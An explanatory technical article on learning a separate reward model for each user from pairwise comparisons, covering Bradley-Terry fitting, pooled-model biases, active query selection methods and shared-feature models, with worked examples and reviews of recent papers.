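# Learning a separate reward model for each user from comparisons, and testing whether the differences are real

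## How a reward is inferred from one person's choices

A reward model assigns a number to each option, such as a chatbot's reply or a robot's movement, so that the options people prefer get higher numbers. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. Usually one reward model serves everybody, but a growing body of research fits a separate one to each person. This raises a statistical problem, because any two people's fitted models will almost always differ, and the difference may not come from what the two people want.

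A person's reward is inferred from their answers to comparison queries, which show them two options and ask which one they prefer. Comparisons suit tastes that are hard to put into words, because a person can choose an option without explaining why. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often cannot fully explain why they like one behaviour better than another.

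### The Bradley-Terry model

A choice shows which option won and nothing about the margin. To get from choices to numbers, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options for some person, then

P(the person chooses A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which gives 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. So people mostly choose the option with the higher reward, but less consistently when the rewards are close.

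The model is fitted by finding the reward function that makes the person's recorded answers most probable, which means minimizing the total logistic loss. The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked. If the model gave that option a probability of 0.82, the loss is 0.20; if it gave it 0.18, the loss is 1.71. When the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, this procedure recovers the true parameters given enough data, according to statistical results collected in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

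Researchers often simplify the reward to a weighted sum of reward features, which are numbers computed from each option. They either design these features by hand or learn them from data. Each person has their own user weights, which set how much each feature raises or lowers the reward for them.

Suppose two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, compare replies that differ only in shortness and warmth. Ana's weights are 1.5 on shortness and 0.5 on warmth. Ben's are −0.5 and 1.5, so he likes warm replies and mildly prefers long ones. Both see a query in which option A is one unit shorter than option B and equally warm. The warmth terms cancel, so Ana chooses A with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82, and Ben chooses it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38.

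A researcher who doesn't know Ana's weights can infer them from her choices, for example by asking her ten queries of this kind. If she picks the shorter reply eight times, the loss is smallest at a weight of log(8/2) = 1.39, which is close to the true weight. If she picks it seven times, the estimate is 0.85, and if nine times, 2.20. If she picks it all ten times, the estimate is infinite unless the researcher limits the size of the weights.

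The 0.82 can be read in two ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a reading in which every annotator (a person paid to answer comparisons) answers deterministically according to their own bias, and the randomness comes entirely from which annotator the researcher draws. That can make sense for a model of a population, but not for a model of Ana alone. Her model requires the second reading, in which Ana herself would choose A about 82 times if asked the same question a hundred times. This is an assumption about her that should be checked.

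### What a pooled model gets wrong

A pooled model is a single reward model fitted to everyone's answers without regard to who gave them. If Ana and Ben answer the query above equally often, option A wins 60% of the time. The weight on shortness that reproduces this rate is about 0.40, which is neither Ana's weight, nor Ben's, nor their average of 0.5.

The shortfall arises because the logistic function flattens as rewards move apart, so Ana's strong preference shifts the choice frequency by less per unit of weight than Ben's mild one does. Wider gaps between the options increase the shortfall. If option A were four units shorter instead of one, Ana would choose it almost always and Ben 12% of the time, the pooled frequency would be 0.56, and the fitted weight would fall to about 0.06. The pooled weight therefore depends partly on which queries the researcher asked.

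The pooled estimate of the average reward can even have the wrong sign. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70% of people value the majority's option at 1 and 30% value it at −4, relative to an alternative worth 0, its average value is −0.5, so people are better off on average with the alternative. Yet the majority's option wins about 52% of comparisons, and the pooled model ranks it first. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would hardly change the result, because they already choose the alternative nearly every time.

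Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which is information that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the pooled model ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most users prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to show that information less often, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

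Aouad and colleagues also work out how much each person influences the pooled estimate. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and feature differences are normally distributed, the estimate points in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's reward weights. In that average, each person's weights are multiplied by the average variance of their choices, so people count for less the more certain their choices are.

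Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. The model gets credit for ranking the winner above the loser, whatever the margin. In practice they use a smooth approximation, because a plain count of correct rankings provides no useful gradient for training. If people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, an option wins more than half of its comparisons exactly when its average reward is higher, and the estimator is guaranteed to recover the direction of the average weights, though not their size. A population with equal numbers of Ana and Ben is symmetric, so the method would find the correct one-to-two ratio between shortness and warmth. The 70-to-30 population is not symmetric, and there the sign estimator would follow the majority, as the pooled model does.

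In Aouad and colleagues' test on 200 language-model personas, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's average ranking from about 12% to 8%. It also beat a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each. On real human-feedback datasets, the sign estimator also predicts preferences more accurately, according to the page for *The Sign Estimator* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

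Other researchers propose collecting more data from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from the result that one comparison per user can be too little to find the option with the highest average reward, even with unlimited users. They show that repeating the same comparison with the same user solves the problem, and that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the ranking has to detect. Ordinary datasets lack these repeats. In an early 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each answer took, on the theory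 that the time carries some of the information about preference strength that the choice leaves out.

All of this corrects the average, but Ben still gets replies that are too short for him. Barreto and colleagues give the extreme case, in which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the majority's reply leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while one that picks replies in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

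They then compare choosing a reply before and after learning who the user is. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers A, and E the average over users. Then

E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ max(E[p], 1 − E[p]).

The right-hand side is the best a system can do without knowing the user, and the left-hand side is the best it can do once it knows. For Ana and Ben, always giving the shorter reply satisfies the user 60% of the time. Giving Ana the shorter reply and Ben the longer one satisfies them 82% and 62% of the time, or 72% on average. The gain exists only because they prefer different replies. On a query where reply A is one unit warmer than the other reply and equally short, both prefer A, and knowing the user adds nothing. Barreto and colleagues add that when all users agree, a model that distinguishes between them may need more training data to reach the same accuracy.

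### Who the "users" are

Papers on personal reward models report results for "users", and the word covers very different things.

Some users are real people. PRISM, one of the main datasets, has ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, with an identifier for each participant. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back to judge personalised models in blind conversations. The methods are meant for real people, but nobody knows real people's true weights, so a researcher can check predictions of their choices but not the weights directly.

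Some researchers simulate users by giving a language model a person's profile or past answers and asking it to choose as that person would. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four systems tested. On individual judgements it did far worse than the participants' own consistency would allow, and the simulated users were much more alike than the real ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a similarly small benefit from showing a language model examples of one evaluator's past judgements. Average accuracy rose from 0.452 to 0.480 on harmlessness and from 0.496 to 0.510 on helpfulness, where random guessing scores 0.333. These averages include some poor configurations.

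The personas in the sign-estimator test are "digital twins", each built from one person's answers to about 500 questions. Aouad and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 88% accuracy for such twins on held-out questions. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that, across 19 studies with twins built from over 500 answers per person, the twins' responses correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average. The twins were also only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. High accuracy and a weak correlation can occur together if most people answer most questions alike. The correlation matters more for a personal reward model, because the model is meant to capture how one person differs from others.

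The remaining users are formulas or other reward models. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 features of each reply, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined a user as a list of 13 likes and dislikes. Such a user always picks the reply with the higher score. In another experiment they used existing reward models as the users and kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Ana and Ben are formulas too. Formulas are useful because the researcher knows the true weights and can check whether a method finds them. But formulas are built to follow a stable reward, so success with them shows only that a method can recover weights if people have them.

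Results from simulated users may therefore not carry over to real people. A method may recover the formulas' weights but fail on people who answer inconsistently. A test on language-model users may get the population's average right while understating how much individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that matching population summaries does not guarantee matching the variation between people.

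### Three rival explanations of a fitted difference

Ana and Ben want different things because the example defines them that way. With real people, the researcher has only the fitted weights. If two people's weights differ, the researcher has to rule out three other explanations before concluding that the people want different things.

The parameters are partly arbitrary. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and Aiyer and Shao have to fix one option's reward at zero for their estimates to be meaningful. The units are also arbitrary. If shortness is measured in units half as large, Ana's weight drops from 1.5 to 0.75 and her predicted choices stay the same. A researcher who designs the features by hand can use the same units for everyone. But if an algorithm learns the features separately for each person, the first number may represent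 shortness in one model and something else in another.

Another is sampling error. Ana's ten answers could easily have produced a weight of 0.85 or of 2.20, so two people with exactly her tastes could get quite different weights. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Pooling everyone's data biases the estimate for anyone who differs from the group, while fitting each person separately makes the estimates noisy because each model has so little data.

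The last is that the answers express no stable preference. People with no view on a question will usually still answer it, and the fitting procedure will turn their answers into weights as it would any others. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising reward models to them.

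Each explanation needs its own check. Collecting more answers per person reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix arbitrary units, and a person who answers from whatever comes to mind can keep doing so no matter how many queries they answer.

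## Choosing which comparisons to show a person

Collecting more answers reduces sampling error, but most people will answer only a few questions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a reward model trained on a single simulated user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. A researcher who already has the reward features only needs to estimate a handful of weights for each user, which takes far fewer answers, and fewer still if the questions are chosen well. Much of the theory about choosing questions comes from robotics, where people compare pairs of robot movements instead of replies.

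### From a belief to a question and back

The researcher starts with a belief about the person's weights, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of weights. An algorithm uses this belief to choose a pair of options, the person picks one, and the algorithm updates the belief. These steps repeat until another question would not be worth the person's time.

The update is Bayes' rule. Let w be the person's weights and d the feature differences between the two options (A's features minus B's). Then

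P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w), where P(A | w) = σ(w · d).

The difference in reward between the two options is w · d, the sum of their feature differences d weighted by w. After the person answers, weights that made that answer likely become more probable and the rest less probable.

Suppose a new person is equally likely to be Ana or Ben. They see a query in which reply A is two units shorter than reply B and one unit less warm, so d = (2, −1). For Ana the reward difference is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and she chooses A with probability 0.92. For Ben it is −2.5, and he chooses A with probability 0.08. If the person chooses A, the probability that they are Ana rises from 0.50 to 0.92. In the query from the previous section, where A was one unit shorter and equally warm, choosing A would have raised it only to 0.68.

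Real people's weights can take any value, so a program can't list every candidate. It usually either averages over a large sample of plausible weights or approximates the probability distribution over weights with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting ones.

### Volume removal and information gain

An early rule was to ask the question whose answer would rule out the most candidate weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this rule, called volume removal, to learn how people want a car to drive. Their algorithm generated both trajectories in each question from scratch, subject to the car's dynamics. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not generate them from scratch.

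For two options, volume removal amounts to choosing the pair that maximizes

1 − p(A)² − p(B)²,

where p(A) is the average of P(A | w) over the current belief, and p(B) = 1 − p(A). The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p(A) is 0.5, so the rule favours questions whose answers the algorithm can't predict.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with two identical options always maximizes volume removal. The person's choice is unpredictable, but it reveals nothing about what they prefer. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query tends to stop at some other pair. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. If the right speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, a robot might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

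Their alternative is to maximize information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(p(A)) − average over w of H(P(A | w)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a two-way choice, measured in bits. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.39 bits when one has probability 0.92, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew the person's weights, because the person answers inconsistently. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

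The table applies both rules to a person who is equally likely to be Ana or Ben.

| Feature difference (shortness, warmth) | Ana chooses A | Ben chooses A | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| (2, −1) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Volume removal gives the identical replies the same score as the best question in the table. Information gain gives them zero, because both terms equal 1 bit and cancel. The (1, 2) query is also worth nothing, because Ana and Ben both confidently choose the same reply. The (1, 0) query helps a little, since Ana leans one way and Ben leans weakly the other way. They give confident and opposite answers only on the (2, −1) query.

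Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching among obstacles. Information gain learned the simulated users' weights faster in all four. They then tested people, 15 on two of the simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The researchers had first asked participants to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers, so the study is weak evidence about people who haven't thought about what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports faster learning with information gain.

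Both rules are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning later ones. Planning the whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues show that when the questions come from a finite set, a greedy sequence about three times as long as the best possible one gathers at least 95% as much information.

They also derive a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, for example for the person's time, the algorithm should stop when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its expected information gain. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits per question and (2, −1) is the best pair available. The first such question is expected to give 0.61 bits. After one answer, a second is expected to give 0.20. If the two answers agree, a third is expected to give only 0.02, so the algorithm stops. If they disagree, the belief returns to fifty-fifty and the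 next question is again expected to give 0.61.

A comparison can also offer a third answer, "about equal". In the version Bıyık and colleagues tested, a person chooses it 46% of the time when the two options are equally good and 15% of the time when their rewards differ by 2.5. Adding this answer reduced wrong choices by the simulated users and stopped identical options from maximizing the volume-removal score.

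The information-gain calculation depends on the assumed choice model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the differences to (4, −2) raises the information gain from 0.61 to 0.94 bits, because Ana and Ben are then predicted to answer almost without error. A real person may be no more consistent on the extreme pair than on the moderate one, in which case the algorithm would become confident too quickly. Bıyık and colleagues list the choice model's accuracy as a limitation of their method and suggest learning a separate choice model for each user.

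### Asking about the least certain direction

Shenfeld and colleagues adapted question selection to language models in a method called PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). PReF learns a few reward features from many users' answers, then estimates only each new user's weights on those features. After each answer, it refits the weights by minimizing the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps the estimate finite.

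It then looks for a pair of replies whose reward difference is as uncertain as possible. For a pair with feature differences d, the uncertainty is proportional to

U(d) = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) dₛdₛᵀ.

Here H is a matrix, unrelated to the entropy above. The sum runs over the questions asked so far, dₛ is the feature difference in question s, pₛ is the fitted probability of choosing A, β is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. Each question adds to H in the direction in which its two replies differed. A question adds most when the fitted model predicts a close choice, because when the model strongly favors one reply, the answer gives little information about the exact size of the weights.

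In the previous section, Ana answered ten questions about shortness and chose the shorter reply eight times. With β = 0.1, her fitted weight is about 1.31, and H is about 1.78 for shortness and 0.1 for warmth. The uncertainty is 0.75 for a pair that differs by one unit of shortness and 3.16 for a pair that differs by one unit of warmth, so PReF would next show her a pair that differs in warmth. Identical replies have an uncertainty of zero, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal.

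The formula comes from a confidence set, a region around the estimated weights that contains the true weights with high probability. U(d) measures how far the predicted reward difference could move if the true weights lay elsewhere in that region. The proven size of the region grows exponentially with the number of features, so it would be a poor error bar. But the size multiplies every pair's uncertainty by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which pair the rule picks.

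PReF can also create the pair. It finds the direction in which the weights are least certain, then steers a language model to write one reply that scores high in that direction and one that scores low. As in Sadigh and colleagues' driving study, it doesn't need a suitable pair to exist already.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each a language model told to like two traits, such as concise and formal replies. PReF scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning, which summarizes a user's answers in a learned code, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The paper's text describes these figures as AUC-ROC, which measures how well the model predicts choices on new pairs (50% is chance), but the table's caption describes them as win rates over unpersonalised replies. Either way, most of PReF's improvement came within the first ten answers.

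A second test used language models playing participants in PRISM. Replies personalised with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10. Replies that followed instructions written by the participants themselves won 61.9% of the time. Part of PReF's efficiency came from its selection rule, since 15 questions chosen by the rule gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

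The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 chosen questions. The volunteers then preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's standard reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), though some preferred it almost always and others were close to indifferent. There was no comparison group whose weights PReF learned from random questions, so the study doesn't show that choosing the questions helped real people. The personalised replies were also revisions of the standard ones, and volunteers never compared a standard reply with a revision made for someone else, so some of the gain could have come from revising the replies rather than personalising them.

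Adaptive questioning makes it harder to compare people. Each question depends on the earlier answers, so Ana and Ben will see different pairs, and their weights will have different margins of error. The matrix H gives a rough estimate of these margins. The margin for Ana's shortness weight is 0.75, more than half the fitted value.

### Finding one good reply

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which looks for the best reply to a single prompt instead of trying to learn all of a person's weights. It chooses from a fixed pool of 20 replies, or 40 for images. The first option in each query is the reply that scores highest under the current weights. The second is the reply that could beat it by the most under any weights still in the confidence set. UserAlign stops and returns the first option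 when no other reply could beat it by more than a small margin.

The standard confidence set is far too wide to be useful for choosing comparisons. It excludes a weight vector only if its logistic loss on the answers exceeds that of the best estimate by more than a margin, which is at least 640 with 64 features. If the weight vector's length is at most 3, each answer can add only about 3 to the loss, so the method could not exclude any weights in the first 200 questions.

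UserAlign avoids this by treating every answer as error-free. If the person chooses A, it discards all weights that would give B the higher reward. This shrinks the set quickly, but one mistaken answer can eliminate the person's true weights. Ana picks the longer reply in 18% of (1, 0) queries, so ten such answers have a 13% chance of all being consistent with her true weights. If no weights fit all the answers, UserAlign keeps only its current best estimate. This immediately meets its stopping condition, so it asks no more questions even though the answers contradict each other.

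*T-POP* (2025) also starts from scratch with each user but doesn't need a fixed pool. It steers a language model word by word to write two replies that suit the current reward estimate and are informative to compare. The user's choice updates the reward model before the next round, while the language model stays unchanged. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026) draws its options from a fixed set of personas built from the user's history. It pairs the current best persona with a challenger chosen for the information the comparison would provide.

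These methods mostly show the person replies they might like best, which makes sense when the goal is to find a good reply. But the fitted weights are then less useful for comparing people, because the weights on features that vary little among those replies remain poorly estimated.

### Starting from what earlier users chose

A method that starts from scratch with each user ignores what other people's answers reveal about a new user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses earlier users' answers to form the starting belief about a new user's preferences. In its test, simulated students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system picks two of six tutor personas, such as a rigorous prover or a patient step-by-step coach, and shows an answer from each. The student then chooses one.

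Every comparison here is also a reply the student has to read, so uninformative or unsuitable pairs have a cost. Puech and colleagues measure it as regret:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown),

where U is how much the student values a persona's answer. The system must show two different personas, so some regret is unavoidable even when it knows the student perfectly. The remainder is excess regret.

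The CODuel method has three main parts. One is a mixture prior, a starting belief made of several bell curves fitted to the answers of earlier users. Each curve describes a recurring pattern of preferences. Another, very broad curve covers people unlike anyone seen so far. Its share of the mixture is at least 20/(20 + n) after n users, so it is at least half after 20 users and at least a tenth after 180. As a new user answers, CODuel updates each curve and gives more weight to those that predict the answers well.

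A lookahead pair rule then chooses the two personas by minimizing

expected regret now + remaining questions × expected regret per question after the answer.

Early in a session, the rule can show a worse pair of personas if the person's answer would improve later choices. On the last question, it shows the two personas with the lowest expected regret.

Finally, CODuel uses an evidence gate to check whether earlier students are a useful guide. It chooses pairs with the mixture only if the mixture has predicted past students' choices better than a model that learned about each student alone. Otherwise, it uses the individual model.

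Compared with showing random pairs, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret on three groups of new students asking about new topics. The same learner removed 27% to 30% when it started from scratch for each student, without information from other users. A reference that knew each student's best weights in advance removed 81% to 85%. CODuel's advantage over learning from scratch grew as more students arrived. Its excess regret was 14–16% lower for the first quarter of students and 27–31% lower for the last quarter.

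Most of the gain came from the prior. Removing it raised excess regret by about 30%. Replacing the lookahead rule with a greedy one raised excess regret by 3.9% in one group, lowered it by 1.4% in another and made no clear difference in the third. The prior also had to describe how much people vary. A single bell curve with a fitted spread did about as well as the mixture overall, but one narrow curve around a typical student raised excess regret by 9% to 30%. On the eight hand-written student profiles, two other methods that learned only the population's average did worse than learning from scratch, probably because they pulled students towards an average that fitted few of them.

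Puech and colleagues ran a negative control to check whether the gain came from shared preferences. They shuffled the persona labels separately for each student and kept the shuffle fixed throughout the session. Each student still had consistent preferences, but one student's liking for the rigorous prover no longer helped predict the next student's. With shuffled labels, CODuel's excess regret was 0.9% lower than without information from other users, with a 95% interval from 0.5% higher to 2.2% lower, so transfer made no detectable difference. Without shuffling, the reduction on the same group of students was about 32%.

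The control gives less support for the evidence gate, because removing the gate hardly changed the result there either. The gate mattered in a separate numerical simulation where users shared no preferences. Without it, CODuel's excess regret was 13% higher than that of learning from scratch.

A language model simulates all of these students from written profiles. Two of the authors judged 204 comparisons, and the simulated choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than the two authors agreed with each other. But the authors were guessing what a fictional student would choose, so this doesn't show that real students would choose the same way. If simulated students are also more alike than real ones, as Kirk and colleagues found for PRISM participants, earlier users would be a weaker guide in practice.

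A learned prior also affects how to interpret a fitted difference between users, because after only a few answers, much of each person's estimated weights comes from other people's data. Two users whose first answers fit different components of the mixture can therefore look like different types before either has answered many questions.

### What the options have to differ in

A comparison reveals preferences only about features on which its options differ. If the two options in every pair Ana sees are equally warm, their warmth terms cancel, and a warmth weight of 0.5 fits her answers exactly as well as −3 or 10. The fitted model still assigns warmth a weight, but that weight comes from the method's assumptions. A penalty on large weights sets it to zero, and a learned prior sets it to something typical of earlier users. A reader who sees only the fitted weight can't tell a person who doesn't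 care about warmth from one who was never asked about it.

Preferences can also stay hidden when both features vary, but always together. If each unit of shortness comes with two units of warmth, every query is a multiple of (1, 2), and Ana and Ben agree on all of these. Such queries would never reveal that Ana likes short replies and Ben prefers long ones.

A chatbot tends to give similar replies to the same prompt. Researchers usually get several replies by sampling one model repeatedly, with a temperature setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The samples may differ in wording but express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that this similarity limits what reward models can learn about people's preferences, even when those preferences differ.

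The paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to avoid this problem. It uses negatively correlated sampling, so when one candidate reply expresses a certain value, the others are more likely to express different ones. According to the paper, this makes diverse preferences easier to learn. The dataset also has more answers per person than PRISM, with a median of 26 conversations per annotator compared with 6. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different people answered the same question.

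The pool of candidate replies limits every selection rule in this section. Information gain can find the most useful pair in a pool, but if all the replies express the same values, no pair will reveal which people prefer different values. PReF generates contrasting replies, but this helps only with contrasts that its features capture. A researcher interested in one feature can also sample pairs that differ mainly on that feature.

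### Asking which feature mattered

A choice between two replies doesn't reveal the reason for it. If Ana picks a reply that is both shorter and warmer, either feature could explain her choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking people about the features as well.

They use the extra answers in two ways. People compare the options on individual features, for example by saying which mushroom has the better colour, as well as choosing between the mushrooms overall. The reward model then minimizes a combined loss:

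loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole options + β × loss on single features.

Here β sets the balance between the two kinds of answer, and 0.5 worked best in their tests.

People also say which features mattered to their choice. The method assumes that any feature they leave out was irrelevant and creates extra training examples by swapping the two options' values for that feature. If a person prefers a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the method adds an example in which that person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1).

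The assumption is risky when a feature matters only a little. In the (2, −1) query, Ana will probably choose the shorter reply and mention only its length. The method then adds a (2, 1) query with the same answer. A warmth weight of zero best explains the two examples together, although her true weight is 0.5. If one person happens to mention a minor feature and another doesn't, extra examples created this way can make the two people look more different than they are.

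In simulations with mushrooms described by six features, combining both kinds of extra information produced accurate rewards from fewer examples than using choices alone. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also held in a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of query, and the combined method again did best. But the researchers gave participants reward functions, taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, and asked them to answer by that score rather than by their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they have been given, which is easier than working out which features drive their own.

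The effect on effort is also uncertain. People who compared individual features found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. The group that also wrote descriptions did not report more difficulty, although each query required more of them. With 12 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with applying the method to chatbot replies. It is simple to swap the colours of two mushrooms, but much harder to swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else about them.

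## Learning shared features and separate weights for each person

The selection rules in the previous section need reward features that are known in advance. A researcher can write these as formulas for a simulated car, but nobody knows the full list of things people care about in chatbot replies, and a fitted reward can't reflect a taste that no feature measures. Recent methods therefore learn the features from the same comparisons as the weights.

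### From written features to learned ones

In Sadigh and colleagues' driving study, different people's answers led to similar reward functions, and cars that followed those functions drove almost identically. Either people want much the same from a car, or the features were too coarse to show how people differ. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) explored the second possibility by adding one learned feature to four hand-written ones.

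The written features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, driving straight and avoiding the other car. The learned feature was the output of a small neural network that took in the car's sideways position, distance from the other car, heading and speed. Katz and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, using the logistic loss on that person's answers.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons. The researchers trained on the first 70 and used the other 30 to pick the best 5 of 40 training runs. They then tested the networks on another 75 comparisons, the same for every driver. The learned feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the written features already predicted best.

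For the driver whose network they examined most closely, the feature was highest when the car drove straight and slightly to the left of the other car. It dropped near the other car and off the road. This one feature combined several aspects of driving, and adding a second learned feature brought no significant improvement.

Katz and colleagues compared the learned rewards across people only by plotting, for each driver, the trajectory with the highest reward among 10,000 candidates. With the written features alone, these trajectories were nearly identical, except for one driver who had often chosen cars going backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied somewhat, which the researchers took as a sign of better personalisation. But each network started from random values and learned from only 70 answers, so two networks trained on the same driver's answers would also differ,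 and the plots don't show by how much. Katz and colleagues proposed combining everyone's data to learn one feature for all users, which is roughly what the language-model methods do.

### One set of features, many sets of weights

In 2025 three groups independently proposed nearly the same model for language models. Barreto and colleagues call theirs the reward-feature model (RFM), and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, whose query rule appeared in the previous section. The third comes from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling. In all three, user u's reward for reply y to prompt x is

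r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that takes the prompt and the reply and outputs K numbers, the reward features. All users share this network, but each user has their own K weights, w_u.

The training data are ordinary comparisons with one addition, a label showing who gave each answer. Training looks for the features and weights that together minimize

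loss = −Σ log σ(w_u · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)]),

where the sum runs over all answers from all raters, the people whose answers train the model. (The loss printed in Barreto and colleagues' paper leaves out the logistic function σ, which the Bradley-Terry model requires.)

Each answer updates the feature network, which everyone shares, and the weights w_u of only the person who answered. Let d be the feature difference between the chosen and rejected replies, and p the probability that the model gave to that choice. A training step moves w_u in proportion to (1 − p) × d and moves d in proportion to (1 − p) × w_u, so answers that the model predicted badly cause larger changes.

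Other people's answers can help predict a new person's. Suppose Ana and Ben have answered three queries often enough to reveal their reward differences, while Cara, a new person, has answered only two.

| Person | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Cara | 1.0 | 1.0 | ? |

For both Ana and Ben, the third number is twice the first minus the second. If the same holds for Cara, her missing number is 1.0, and she will choose option A with probability 0.73. The researcher can work this out without knowing that query 1 was about shortness and query 2 about warmth. But with only two people, a rule like this almost always exists. It is evidence of shared features only if it also predicts the answers of people whose data weren't used to find it.

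Real training data contain single choices instead of exact reward differences, and most people never see most queries. The network can still score a new reply because it computes the features from the text.

In a step called adaptation, the researcher freezes the features and fits only the new user's K weights. The loss is then that of an ordinary logistic regression, which is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Barreto and colleagues also favor keeping the reward linear in the weights because developers can then add written features for qualities such as safety or factuality. Developers can also use existing methods to steer a language model towards any weighted sum of rewards, without retraining it for each person.

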